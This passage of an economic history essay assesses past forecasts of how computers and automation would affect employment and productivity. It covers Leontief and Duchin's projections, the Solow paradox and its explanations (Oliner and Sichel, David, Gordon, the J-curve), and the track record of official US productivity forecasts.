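Leontief and Duchin projected the number of clerical workers much more accurately than the clerical share of employment, but only because two errors nearly canceled: their clerical share was far too small and their total employment far too large. Scenario 3 implies that the number of clerical workers would rise about 13 percent from 1978 to 2000. In census data, it rose 20 percent from 1980 to 2000, from 18.8 to 22.6 million. Their figures also imply a need for more than 150 million workers in 2000, but the census that year found 129.7 million people at work, a third more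 than in 1980.

### Too much productivity in the office, too little elsewhere

The error in total employment came from assuming no technical progress after 1980 outside computer-based equipment. Leontief and Duchin took their path of final demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had assumed that productivity would grow as it had in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They used that demand but left out most of the productivity growth. Saving 11.7 percent of labor over twenty years amounts to productivity growth of only about 0.6 percent a year.

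Wherever computers had little effect, employment therefore had to grow as fast as output. Hunt and Hunt, who obtained unpublished figures from Duchin, found that the number of farmers and farmworkers in Scenario 4 rose 46 percent between 1982 and 1995, after decades of decline. They called this an artifact of the model. The assumption behind it isolated the effect of computers, but it also made the totals and shares useless as forecasts for 2000 and inflated the projections for the production jobs that were about to shrink.

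For office work, by contrast, the assumptions were biased toward overstating the labor saved. The 80 percent saving for word processing came from a trade magazine. Leontief and Duchin cited other studies with savings of 20 percent and of up to 50 percent, and Hunt and Hunt criticized them for choosing the most optimistic figure without explaining why. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that any extra demand for typing would be temporary. This is doubtful. Hunt and Hunt expected word processing to lead to more drafts, more form letters and more frequently updated reports. They also noted that an office with one secretary does not dismiss her because she types faster.

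The deeper problem was that in most input-output models, firms and customers buy the same quantities whatever the price, which rules out the scale effect. The National Academies describe a study of five US industries between 1960 and 1980, which found that new technology lowered prices enough to raise total employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminum. But in steel and automobiles, demand grew too little to make up for the labor saved. Paul Osterman found that in offices, computers reduced the number of clerks and managers employed between 1972 and 1978, and that employers added some back within a few years, though generally fewer than they had cut.

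### How much the fixed path of demand excuses

Leontief and Duchin calculated the labor needed to produce a given output, not how many people would be unemployed. They wrote that it was "not yet possible to pass a final verdict" on technological unemployment by 2000. In Scenario 4, they adjusted demand until everyone had work, so the scenario could not have shown a general shortage of jobs, whatever they assumed about computers. Critics who cite the 20 million figure as a failed prediction of mass joblessness misread it.

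But this defense means the projection's best-known number can't be tested, because nobody can observe how many workers the United States would have needed in 2000 with the technology of 1980. The occupational shares can be tested, and the defense does little to excuse their errors. Scenarios 3 and 4 had much the same mix of occupations despite very different levels of demand, so a better guess about economic growth would not have corrected the figures for managers or clerks. Those figures were wrong because they depended on mistaken judgments about what office machines would do.

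### Horses and tractors

Leontief was bolder in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an essay he wrote alone and based on his testimony to Congress. He warned that technological unemployment was about to change from a "benign" form, in which people chose shorter hours, to an involuntary one. The working week had stopped shrinking in the 1940s, while new labor-saving machines kept coming into use. He proposed shortening the week again and supplementing workers' incomes.

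The essay correctly argues that rising output per worker does not prove that employers will keep needing workers. As tractors replaced horses on farms, the harvest per remaining horse rose even though farmers were getting rid of their horses. Likewise, calls per telephone operator would become infinite on the day the last operator was dismissed.

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) argued that people would gradually lose their place as the main factor of production, as horses had on farms once tractors arrived. In an excerpt on the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he reasoned that a machine could in principle replace anyone whose job consists of following specific instructions. In a newsletter of April 1983, he called it "a simple fact that fewer people will be needed".

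Leontief's work with Duchin projected that the main problem until 2000 would be a shortage of labor. This is compatible with his comparison of workers to horses only if the comparison applies to a later period, and he gave it no date. The comparison also assumes that machines will eventually do every kind of work more cheaply than people. Farmers had few other uses for horses, but Leontief and Duchin projected a growing need for engineers and computer specialists.

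In a 1982 essay in *Scientific American*, Leontief described a chronic rise in unemployment from one business cycle to the next. This fairly described the 1970s, and the unemployment rate passed 10 percent in the month the essay appeared. But Conversable Economist points out that the rate later fell to 5.5 percent or lower several times, including in the mid-1990s. The same post credits Leontief for asking who would receive the income that machines produced, because inequality did increase.

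### Robots and office jobs

Forecasters of robot use made similar errors about the speed of adoption. In 1985 David Howell, who also used input-output analysis, considered six scenarios for the number of industrial robots in the United States in 1990, from 72,000 to 285,000, and calculated net job losses of 168,000 to 718,000. The country had slightly more than 25,000 robots in 1986, according to the National Academies. That number would have had to grow 30 percent a year for four years to reach Howell's lowest figure and 84 percent a year to reach his highest. At his ratio of jobs lost per robot, the robots in use in 1986 would have displaced about 60,000 workers, or 0.3 percent of manufacturing employment.

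Robert Ayres and Steven Miller had published a more alarming estimate in 1983, that robots could do up to 4 million manufacturing jobs by 2005. Their sample was 16 firms, nearly all in the car industry. An estimate for 1990 that allowed for the cost and pace of adoption was 68,000 to 134,000 jobs.

The Office of Technology Assessment rejected other forecasts' assumption that demand for information would keep growing fast enough to offset the labor saved in offices. It thought the number of office jobs would most likely peak in the 1990s and then decline, though it called this "by no means certain". It was right that clerical jobs would suffer most and that professional work would keep expanding, but the number of office jobs did not peak in the 1990s. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerical workers together rose from 46.2 percent of employment in 1989 to 48.5 percent in 1999, while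 total employment also grew.

The agency's reasoning in *Automation of America's Offices* depended on a large productivity gain that had not yet occurred. It compared the gain to water building up behind a dam of institutional inertia, and expected a flood of staff cuts once the dam broke, unless workers moved into new jobs and industries. In 1985 the agency still had to explain why the effects of computers were so hard to find after firms had been installing them for two decades.

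## The Solow paradox and the forecasts made about computers and productivity

In 1987, two years after the Office of Technology Assessment had struggled to find the effects of office computers, Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the less famous sentence before it, he observed that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) quotes both sentences.

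Solow was describing the past, not making a forecast. But businesses had been spending as if computers would make them more productive. According to Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), information equipment rose from 22 percent of US spending on durable equipment in 1977 to 34 percent in 1997. Enthusiasts kept promising gains. The New York Review of Books reports that in the 1990s the consultant Michael Moynihan expected the "information superhighway" to be the greatest single source of growth over the next two decades.

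### Two slowdowns and a surge

The first two rows of the table come from Triplett. The others come from Oliner and Sichel's *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), which uses revised data and a slightly different definition of business, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

| US business, growth per year | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| After 1973, as measured in 1998 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
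| 1974–90, revised | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 1991–95, revised | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 1996–99, revised | 2.7% | 1.3% |

Output per hour doubles in 25 years if it grows 2.9 percent a year, but rises by less than a third if it grows 1.1 percent a year. Figures available at the time showed the slowdown deepening as personal computers spread through offices. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that labor productivity grew only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, half a percentage point less than from 1972 to 1988.

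Productivity growth picked up around 1995 and stayed fast for about ten years. Around 2005 it slowed again, to half that rate or less, and it slowed in other rich countries too.

Solow's remark combines two questions: why so much spending on computers had produced so little measured growth, and why growth had slowed after 1973. An answer to the first may not answer the second, and Zvi Griliches, the economist who had studied hybrid corn, insisted on treating them separately. In 1997 he said the slowdown was "a problem, but not a computer problem".

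Triplett reviewed seven explanations of the paradox. Four of them imply different later outcomes, so they can be scored as forecasts.

| Explanation for the weak figures | What should have followed |
|---|---|
| Computers were too small a share of capital | A larger contribution once firms owned enough of them |
| Statisticians were missing the output | No recovery in the figures until their methods improved |
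| Firms had not yet reorganized around computers | A delayed rise in TFP, especially in industries that use computers |
| The gains were small, or came at other firms' expense | No lasting rise |

### The small-share argument in numbers

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists who worked at the Federal Reserve, took up the question in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). They later summed up their answer by saying that there had been no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations". Their argument rests on a formula from growth accounting:

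contribution to output growth = computers' share of income × growth of computer capital

Computers' share of income is the part of business income that firms earn by using computers. Nobody can observe it, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it by assuming that a dollar invested in computers earns the same net return as a dollar invested in any other capital. For personal computers in 1997, they added a net return of 4 percent, depreciation of 30 percent and a yearly fall in computer prices of 34 percent, for a total of 68 percent. A firm with $1,000 worth of computers therefore had to earn $680 a year from them to make the purchase worthwhile.

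Even at that rate, computers' share of income was tiny because firms owned few of them compared with buildings, vehicles and other machinery. In 1993 computers made up about 2 percent of the capital stock. The table applies the formula to three periods, using Oliner and Sichel's figures from 2000.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
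| Growth of hardware per year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Share × growth, in percentage points | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Contribution calculated year by year | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| The same, with software and communications equipment | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

In the early 1990s, computer hardware added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, while the slowdown after 1973 had reduced it by 1.8 points. For computers to make up that loss while their stock grew 17.5 percent a year, they would have had to earn about 10 percent of all business income, seven times their actual share.

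Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earn only a normal return, but in 1994 they had found that the effect was small even with unusually high returns. Allowing for such returns raised hardware's contribution from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4. The test mattered because computers that earn a normal return can't have a large effect until firms own a great many of them, and several economists believed that computers earned more than other capital.

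Triplett raises a more serious problem with the formula. It measures what computers add to output and labor productivity, but he thinks Solow must have meant TFP, which need not rise when firms buy more computers. The small-share argument therefore does little to explain why TFP growth had almost stopped. Oliner and Sichel concede that their method does not explain the slowdown of the 1970s, which remains a "mysterious deceleration".

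For the late 1990s, the same formula gives a contribution more than twice as large. Most of the increase came from the stock of computers growing twice as fast, after computer prices began to fall more steeply. Computers' share of income rose only from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and with the old growth rate of 17.5 percent, that would have lifted hardware's contribution from 0.25 to 0.32 points. The increase therefore did little to confirm the forecast that computers would matter once firms owned enough of them. An economist who knew the formula in 1994 could have predicted the surge only by also predicting the steeper fall in prices. The small-share argument explains both the weak years and the strong ones, but only with figures that became available afterward.

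### Output that statisticians missed

Griliches pointed out in 1994 that more than 70 percent of private US investment in computers had gone into trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. Statisticians measure output badly in these industries, and in some it is unclear what the output is, so any gains from computers there might not appear in the data.

Cash machines show how hard it would be to correct the statistics. A withdrawal from a machine costs a bank about half as much as one from a teller, but customers make about twice as many withdrawals to take out the same amount of money, so the bank saves little. The main benefit is convenience, which the statistics left out because banks usually didn't charge for the machines. To include it, a statistician would need to know what it is worth. The value of using a machine instead of a teller has limits, since one large bank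 quickly lost many customers when it tried to steer them away from its tellers.

Measurement errors can explain the slowdown, though, only if they grew after 1973. If statisticians had missed the same amount of growth every year since the 1940s, true growth would have been higher than reported in both periods, and the drop between them would be the same. The errors could have grown because the badly measured industries expanded, from about 50 percent of private output in 1947–69 to 60 percent in 1969–90. David calculates that this shift lowered measured productivity growth by 0.13 percentage points a year, less than 12 percent of the slowdown. Triplett adds that such a shift is gradual, while productivity growth dropped abruptly.

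It is less clear how much new products distort the statistics, because nobody knows how much better the new products were. Statisticians tend to add a new product to their price indexes late, after its price has already fallen steeply, so they overstate inflation and understate output. Many people in the 1990s believed that new products were appearing faster than ever. Triplett thought they were wrong to look at the number of new products rather than the proportional growth, which is what matters for productivity. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so the later increase was larger in number but much smaller in proportion. David replied that stores were also replacing products faster. If the average supermarket stocked half of all new products, new products' share of its shelves rose from about 9 percent in the mid-1970s to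 46 percent in 1992.

The surge is the best evidence against mismeasurement as the main explanation, because it appeared in official figures that still measured services poorly. Statisticians had since improved the consumer price index, which could have created a false acceleration, but Oliner and Sichel adjusted the earlier data to match and still found that productivity growth had accelerated.

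Mismeasurement did matter in the short run. Daly (2026) reports in *The AI Moment?* that the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in productivity growth, and that only later revisions showed one had begun. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, distrusted those figures because they fit poorly with the surge in investment and with what executives told him. He suggested that computers would bring sustained productivity growth, so the economy could grow faster without inflation and the Fed would not need to raise interest rates. His forecast proved right within a few years. Daly, now president of the San Francisco Fed, credits his method. But she notes that deregulation, globalization and stable food and energy prices also helped the economy in the 1990s, so the low inflation of those years does not prove that he was right about computers.

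### Electric motors and computers

The economic historian Paul David proposed in 1990 that computers were following the path of electricity. His main evidence, which Triplett quotes, was that electric power did not affect productivity growth in American manufacturing until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Even then, electric motors drove only slightly more than half of factory machinery.

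In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that drove all the machines through belts. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone gained little. Bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines to suit the work. That change took a long time, because it meant redesigning the factory and retraining its workers, and it didn't pay to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. David expected firms to need a similarly long time to reorganize around computers.

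Triplett thought the comparison with electricity was misleading because the prices of the two technologies behaved differently. Electricity only began to get cheaper in its fourth decade, while the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years. When electricity was expensive, it went first into new uses, such as factories built away from rivers, and old mills kept their water wheels. Computers were cheap enough to replace calculators and punched-card sorters almost at once. Triplett also argued that firms computerize their most valuable tasks first, so later uses are worth less. As a student he had to wait to use a computer, but by 1998 the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it. If he was right, there was no reason to expect a large, delayed gain in productivity.

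Productivity growth had already begun to rise when Triplett wrote, so David predicted its direction better than Triplett did. David's timing is harder to judge because it depends on when the forty years began. If they began with commercial computers in the early 1950s, the rise was due in the early 1990s, close to when it happened. If they began with the first microprocessors in the early 1970s, it was due in the early 2010s, when productivity growth was weak. If they began with personal computers around 1980, it was due in about 2020.

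David was still cautious in January 2000, when he wrote that the recent improvement had yet to reverse the productivity slowdown and that the future "may well" bring a strong resurgence. David and Wright (1999) had also looked to history in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* and found signs of faster TFP growth to come. Revised data show that labor productivity had by then been growing at 2.7 percent a year since 1996.

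The surge also fits Triplett's emphasis on prices better than it fits his conclusion. An enormous investment boom followed a sharp fall in computer prices. Productivity could have risen without that boom if firms had simply learned to use the computers they already owned. Separating David's explanation from the small-share argument requires looking at TFP in the industries that use computers.

### Waste and redistribution

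The pessimists of the 1990s could cite many examples of waste. A computer project at the US tax agency failed at a cost of more than $3 billion, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion. Firms scrapped working machines because new software would not run on them, and employees spent time learning new commands for old tasks.

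Some of one firm's gains come from another firm's losses. A trader who gets information a second earlier makes money at the expense of slower traders, and the economy produces nothing extra. Economists who studied the stock market in 1992 concluded that better information there mainly changed who received the gains. If much computer spending only shifted gains in this way, studies of individual firms would show high returns that don't appear in the national totals. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that multiply the results of such studies by the number of firms.

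In 1999, Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, quantified the pessimistic case. He assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and that the disruption grows with the pace of investment. He estimated that computers had reduced annual growth by 0.34 percentage points from 1974 to 1984 and by 0.27 points from 1985 to 1998. But he expected them to add about half a point a year in the long run, once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated the disruption from the transition, because mature computer systems also need constant support and training.

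The forecast that computers would never raise aggregate productivity was proved wrong in the late 1990s. The evidence of waste can still help explain why the gains were smaller than the spending on computers suggested.

### Accounting for the acceleration

Two studies published in 2000, one by Oliner and Sichel and the other, *Raising the Speed Limit*, by Jorgenson and Stiroh, split the acceleration of labor productivity into its parts. Jorgenson and Stiroh defined output more broadly and covered slightly different years, but the two studies' totals are close.

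| Change in annual growth, in percentage points | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1990–95 to 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Labor composition | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| TFP | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Labor productivity | +1.05 | about +1.0 |

Nearly all the extra capital in Oliner and Sichel's account was information technology, which contributed 0.46 points. They also attributed 0.26 points of the TFP increase to firms that made computers and their chips. Together these contributions total 0.72 points, about two-thirds of the acceleration.

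Oliner and Sichel estimated total factor productivity in chip and computer making from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while input prices hold steady, chip makers must be getting more efficient or they would go out of business. Weak demand could also have pushed prices down, but it should have hurt profits too. The profit margin of Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99.

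If firms were finally reorganizing around computers, as David expected, TFP should have risen among the firms that bought them. Oliner and Sichel found that TFP in businesses outside computer and chip making contributed 0.32 points to the acceleration. Some of this may have come from the use of computers, but they could not tell how much because TFP is a residual. Jorgenson and Stiroh were more skeptical after looking at individual industries. Finance, insurance, real estate and other services had bought many computers, but their productivity still grew slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that gains were spreading from computer makers to computer users, though they acknowledged that poor measurement of services might hide some.

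The internet had also added little to growth by 1999. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales that year and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost, which gave a saving of $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output. Spread over four years, that is well under 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. If the internet, Moynihan's information superhighway, was driving growth in the 1990s, it did so mainly by giving firms a reason to buy equipment.

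The two studies ended with different expectations. Oliner and Sichel suspected that a "sizable portion" of the boost would last for the next several years, and it did. Jorgenson and Stiroh stressed that growth now depended heavily on technical progress in a few industries. Computer prices had fallen 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, up from 15 percent a year from 1990 to 1995, and the two economists saw no guarantee that the faster decline would continue.

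### Robert Gordon's dissent

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that the "new economy" hardly existed outside the factories that made computers. He removed the part of the acceleration in productivity growth that he attributed to the business cycle, since productivity often rises quickly in a boom, and the part that came from new methods of measuring prices. That left a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in trend growth.

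He then calculated what computer makers had contributed. Using data that he updated after a revision of the national accounts, the sum is as follows:

before 1995: 0.9% of output × 25.1% annual productivity growth = 0.23 points

after 1995: 1.5% of output × 35.1% annual productivity growth = 0.53 points

The difference is 0.3 points. In Gordon's original paper, this equaled the whole rise in the trend, so a sector with 1.5 percent of output had produced all of the lasting improvement.

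The revision weakened this conclusion. With the new data, Gordon's estimate of the rise in the trend was 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for everyone other than computer makers. Oliner and Sichel agreed with him almost exactly about computer makers, but disagreed with him about how much of the remaining acceleration to attribute to the boom. They doubted that anyone could separate trend from cycle in the middle of an expansion.

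Productivity growth stayed fast through the 2001 recession and until about 2005. If the boom had caused most of the acceleration, growth should have fallen back in that recession, so Gordon probably attributed too much to the business cycle. His claim that the gains came from a narrow part of the economy has held up better.

### A test on manufacturing

In 2014 Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether industries that invested heavily in computers had become more productive than others. They used data on 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. For each industry, they calculated the share of investment that went into computers and tracked the inflation-adjusted value of goods shipped per worker.

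Industries one standard deviation above the average in computer investment gained about 10 percent per decade on the others, but this came almost entirely from the industries that make computers. When Acemoglu and colleagues removed those, the computer-intensive industries had an advantage of a few percentage points at most in the late 1990s. It shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

They then tried another measure, based on surveys from 1988 and 1993 of how many plants in five high-tech sectors used 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. By this measure, productivity did rise faster in the industries that used more of the technologies, although the advantage stopped growing around 1999.

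Output in the computer-intensive industries fell relative to other industries from the 1990s on, which is more surprising because an industry that cuts its costs with computers should be able to lower its prices and sell more. Output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. Lower prices could explain the fall in sales revenue if customers bought little more in response, but the quantity sold fell too. Quality improvements that statisticians missed could explain the measured fall in quantity, but not the fall in revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that earlier announcements that the paradox was over "may have been premature".

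This counts against the view that reorganization eventually paid off, but the test covers only manufacturing, while most computer investment went into services. It also compares industries with one another, so it would miss any gain that all of them shared. The results match the finding by Gordon and by Jorgenson and Stiroh that the largest measured gains were in making computers.

### The productivity J-curve

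*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) combined the argument about reorganization with the one about measurement. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it also has to redesign its processes, train its staff and develop new products. These are investments, because they cost money now and pay off later. But national accounts mostly leave them out, since they are harder to see and count than machines.

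Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For three years, 10 of them stop making goods and plan how the firm will use its new computers. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to fall by 10 percent. But the firm is still producing 100 units' worth a year, because each year's plans are worth 10 units. After three years, the firm owns plans worth 30 units, and the 10 workers return to making goods. If the plans earn a return of 20 percent, they add 6 units a year, and measured output rises to 106.

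Statisticians now record a jump from 90 to 106, or nearly 18 percent. They credit it to TFP because they never counted the plans as capital. Properly measured, TFP hasn't changed, because the firm invested 30 units and is earning a normal return on them. The official figures understated productivity growth at the start and overstated it at the end, so measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Kiley's adjustment costs had much the same effect, but he treated the disruption as a loss, while in the J-curve it creates an asset.

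Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software raises US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. The effect was larger for software than for hardware and was still under way. Their working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the increase at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. Both figures depend on a model because nobody records this investment directly.

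The estimates also suggest that the J-curve can't explain the slowdown that began around 2005. For the gap between true and official TFP to widen from 11.3 percent in 2004 to 15.9 percent in 2017, true TFP must have grown about 0.3 points a year faster than the official figures show. Labor productivity growth had fallen by more than a full point, from above 2.5 percent to half that rate or less, so adding 0.3 points would make up for only a small part of the loss. The correction explains even less of the slowdown because it also raises growth before 2005, when the 11.3 percent gap opened.

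### Whether "wait longer" can be refuted

In a book chapter on the later slowdown, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a technology and disappointing statistics can both be right, because the statistics describe the past and the optimists are talking about the future. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* that economists have since revived Solow's remark for AI, and some expect another J-curve. The argument is reasonable, but taken alone it makes a forecast impossible to disprove, because forecasters can explain weak productivity as a sign that firms are still reorganizing and strong productivity as a sign that they have finished.

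David's version is especially hard to test because it sets no limit on the obstacles, so no delay could prove it wrong. He wrote that the benefits of a new technology usually take decades, that firms may waste resources on approaches that fail, and that nothing guarantees success. He called the habit of seeing a bright distant future clearly while missing the obstacles nearby "technological presbyopia", which is a fair description of the enthusiasts' mistake.

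As with an S-curve of adoption, the claim that computers will raise productivity growth is testable only if the forecaster sets a starting point and a deadline in advance. Someone who predicted in 1990 that this would happen within forty years of the first commercial machines would have taken a real risk of being wrong, and would have been nearly right.

Other evidence could count against the claim before any deadline passes. If firms are reorganizing, they should be spending heavily on training, software and new processes. If a technology has spread widely without such spending, there is no hidden investment to pay off later. Early adopters should also be ahead, because they have had more time. If they are no more productive after ten or fifteen years than similar firms that waited, more time is unlikely to help. And if computers lower costs, the industries that use them most should gain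 sales. Acemoglu and colleagues found the opposite in manufacturing, so their result on output damages the claim more than their result on productivity does.

The J-curve explanation can also fail if measured productivity does not rise after hidden investment slows. It should rise because workers go back to producing things that statisticians count. If it has not risen within a few years, the investment was probably wasted. A defender can say that firms are still investing, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do for software, but that is a claim about spending, which researchers can at least try to check.

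### After the surge

Solow's remark stopped being true in the late 1990s, when computers appeared in the productivity statistics through both the firms that bought them and the firms that made them. Economists who had expected this, including David and Greenspan, were right about the direction of the change. Oliner and Sichel best explained why it hadn't happened earlier, although no one could have used their formula to predict when it would.

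But the surge made up for only a small part of the earlier slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1948–73 rate, output per hour would have been about 47 percent higher in 1995. The surge added about 11 percent, from an extra 1.05 percentage points of growth a year for ten years. Economists still disagree about why growth slowed after 1973, and if computers didn't cause the slowdown, there was little reason to expect them to reverse it.

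The length of the surge also counts against the comparison with electricity. Anyone who relied on that comparison in 2000 would have been right to expect a surge, but would have expected it to last longer than it did. Daly dates electricity's strong productivity gains to 1920–40, and David thought that mass production, which electric factories made possible, supported rapid growth well into the postwar period. The surge from computers lasted about ten years. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Paul Krugman credits the example of electricity with helping economists predict the delayed payoff, but he calls the boom's early end disappointing.

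Krugman also points out that no radical new technology drove the productivity boom after the war. Productivity can grow quickly without a famous invention and slowly during a technological revolution, so forecasting it from the importance of a technology is risky. Extending a recent trend is also risky. In 2000, about five years before the surge ended, Jorgenson and Stiroh noted that official forecasters were rapidly raising their growth projections.

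## Official projections of productivity growth since the 1990s

Official forecasters were raising their productivity projections in 2000. These projections come out every year, so anyone can count their errors. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecasts behind the US federal budget. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which it asks a few dozen economists each winter how fast productivity will grow on average over the current year and the next nine, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files*. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's forecasts since 2010.

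### Three shifts in the American trend

Labor productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, but its average can stay much the same for decades. In a review of its own forecasts, CBO (2023) identifies three changes in that average that surprised forecasters: a slowdown in 1974, a surge starting in 1997 and another slowdown in 2006. By its figures, growth averaged 2.8 percent a year before 1974, about 1.5 percent from then until the surge, more than 3 percent during the surge and 1.4 percent from 2006 to 2022.

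*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects forecasts that economists published at the time. In 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers put long-run productivity growth at 2.8 percent. It lowered its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, so it took about five years to reach the new rate. In the 1990s, forecasts were revised upward with a similar delay.

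| Forecast of long-run growth, by year made | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Two of the three forecasts were lower in 1997 than in 1995, although growth was picking up. All three then rose by half a percentage point or more in 2000. Individual economists' estimates followed a similar pattern. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent in 1997. Robert Gordon, a skeptic of the "new economy", raised his estimate from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.5 percent by 2003.

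The economists in the survey were still optimistic when productivity growth slowed again. Their ten-year forecast was 2.5 percent in 2005 and 2.44 percent in 2006, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2006). The bank's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009) reports a lower forecast of 1.9 percent.

The next table compares four of the survey's forecasts with what followed and with a naive benchmark, the average growth rate from 1948 to the year of the forecast. The benchmark and the outcomes are approximate because they come from CBO's averages for whole periods.

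| Ten years starting in | Survey forecast | Average since 1948 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 2004 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 2006 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The survey's forecast was 1.5 percentage points too low in 1997 and about a point too high in 2004 and 2006. At the rate forecast in 2006, output per hour would have risen 27 percent in ten years, but it rose only about 15 percent. The forecast for the 2010s was half a point too high. The 2000 forecast of 2.4 percent was close to the outcome, but only because six years of fast growth and four of slow growth roughly averaged out.

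The benchmark's four errors add up to 3.1 points and the survey's to 3.9, so ignoring all recent news would have given slightly better forecasts. But the comparison favors the benchmark, because these years all lie near a shift in the trend, where a long average does well, and because the benchmark uses revised figures that nobody had in 1997. By 2009 the survey was more accurate than the benchmark.

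CBO found that its forecasts of output growth, those of the president's administration and an average of about 50 private forecasts all tended to have large errors at the same times, so asking more forecasters would not have helped much. CBO's two-year forecasts of output growth have had an average error of almost zero since 1980, but this average hides the fact that they were mostly too low in the 1980s and 1990s and mostly too high after 2000.

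### How a forecaster learns about a trend

In a typical year, productivity growth differs from its trend by about 1.5 percentage points, which is also roughly the size of the shifts in 1974 and 1997. One very good year could therefore mean a new trend or just a good year. Edge and colleagues describe how forecasters deal with this using a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

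The gain is the fraction of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. The best value depends on how much the trend moves compared with the yearly noise. Edge and colleagues use 0.115, which is best if the trend's typical yearly movement is about one-eighth the size of the noise.

Suppose trend productivity growth jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 percent and, with no noise, productivity then grows exactly 2.5 percent every year. In the first year, growth exceeds the forecaster's estimate by 1 point, and the forecaster raises the estimate by 0.115 points, to about 1.6 percent. The gap is smaller the next year, so the forecaster raises the estimate by less.

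| Estimate of the trend after | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.115 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Gain of 0.219 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

With the lower gain, the forecaster takes almost six years to absorb half of the change. With the higher gain, the forecaster adjusts faster but more often mistakes a temporary change for a lasting one. After one year in which growth is 3 points above trend by chance, the forecaster raises the estimate by 0.66 points with the higher gain and 0.35 with the lower. Nobody knows which gain is right. Edge and colleagues cite an estimate whose margin of error includes zero, so the data cannot rule out that the trend never changes.

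When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the figures available at the time, it closely followed the survey's forecasts from 1995 to 2004, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. It also tracked the Council of Economic Advisers' forecasts reasonably well in the late 1970s.

The rule matched the forecasts of the 1990s only with the productivity figures as first published, which statisticians later revised. In January 1997, they reported that productivity had grown 0.7 percent in 1996. Two years later, they raised that figure to 2.5 percent. Their figure for 1994 went from 2.2 percent to 0.5 and eventually to 1.3. Then, in late 1999, they overhauled the national accounts and, among other changes, began to count software as investment. The new methods alone added 0.4 percentage points to annual output growth for 1987–94. Forecasters' estimates jumped in early 2000 because they were responding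 to these revisions as well as to another year of good growth.

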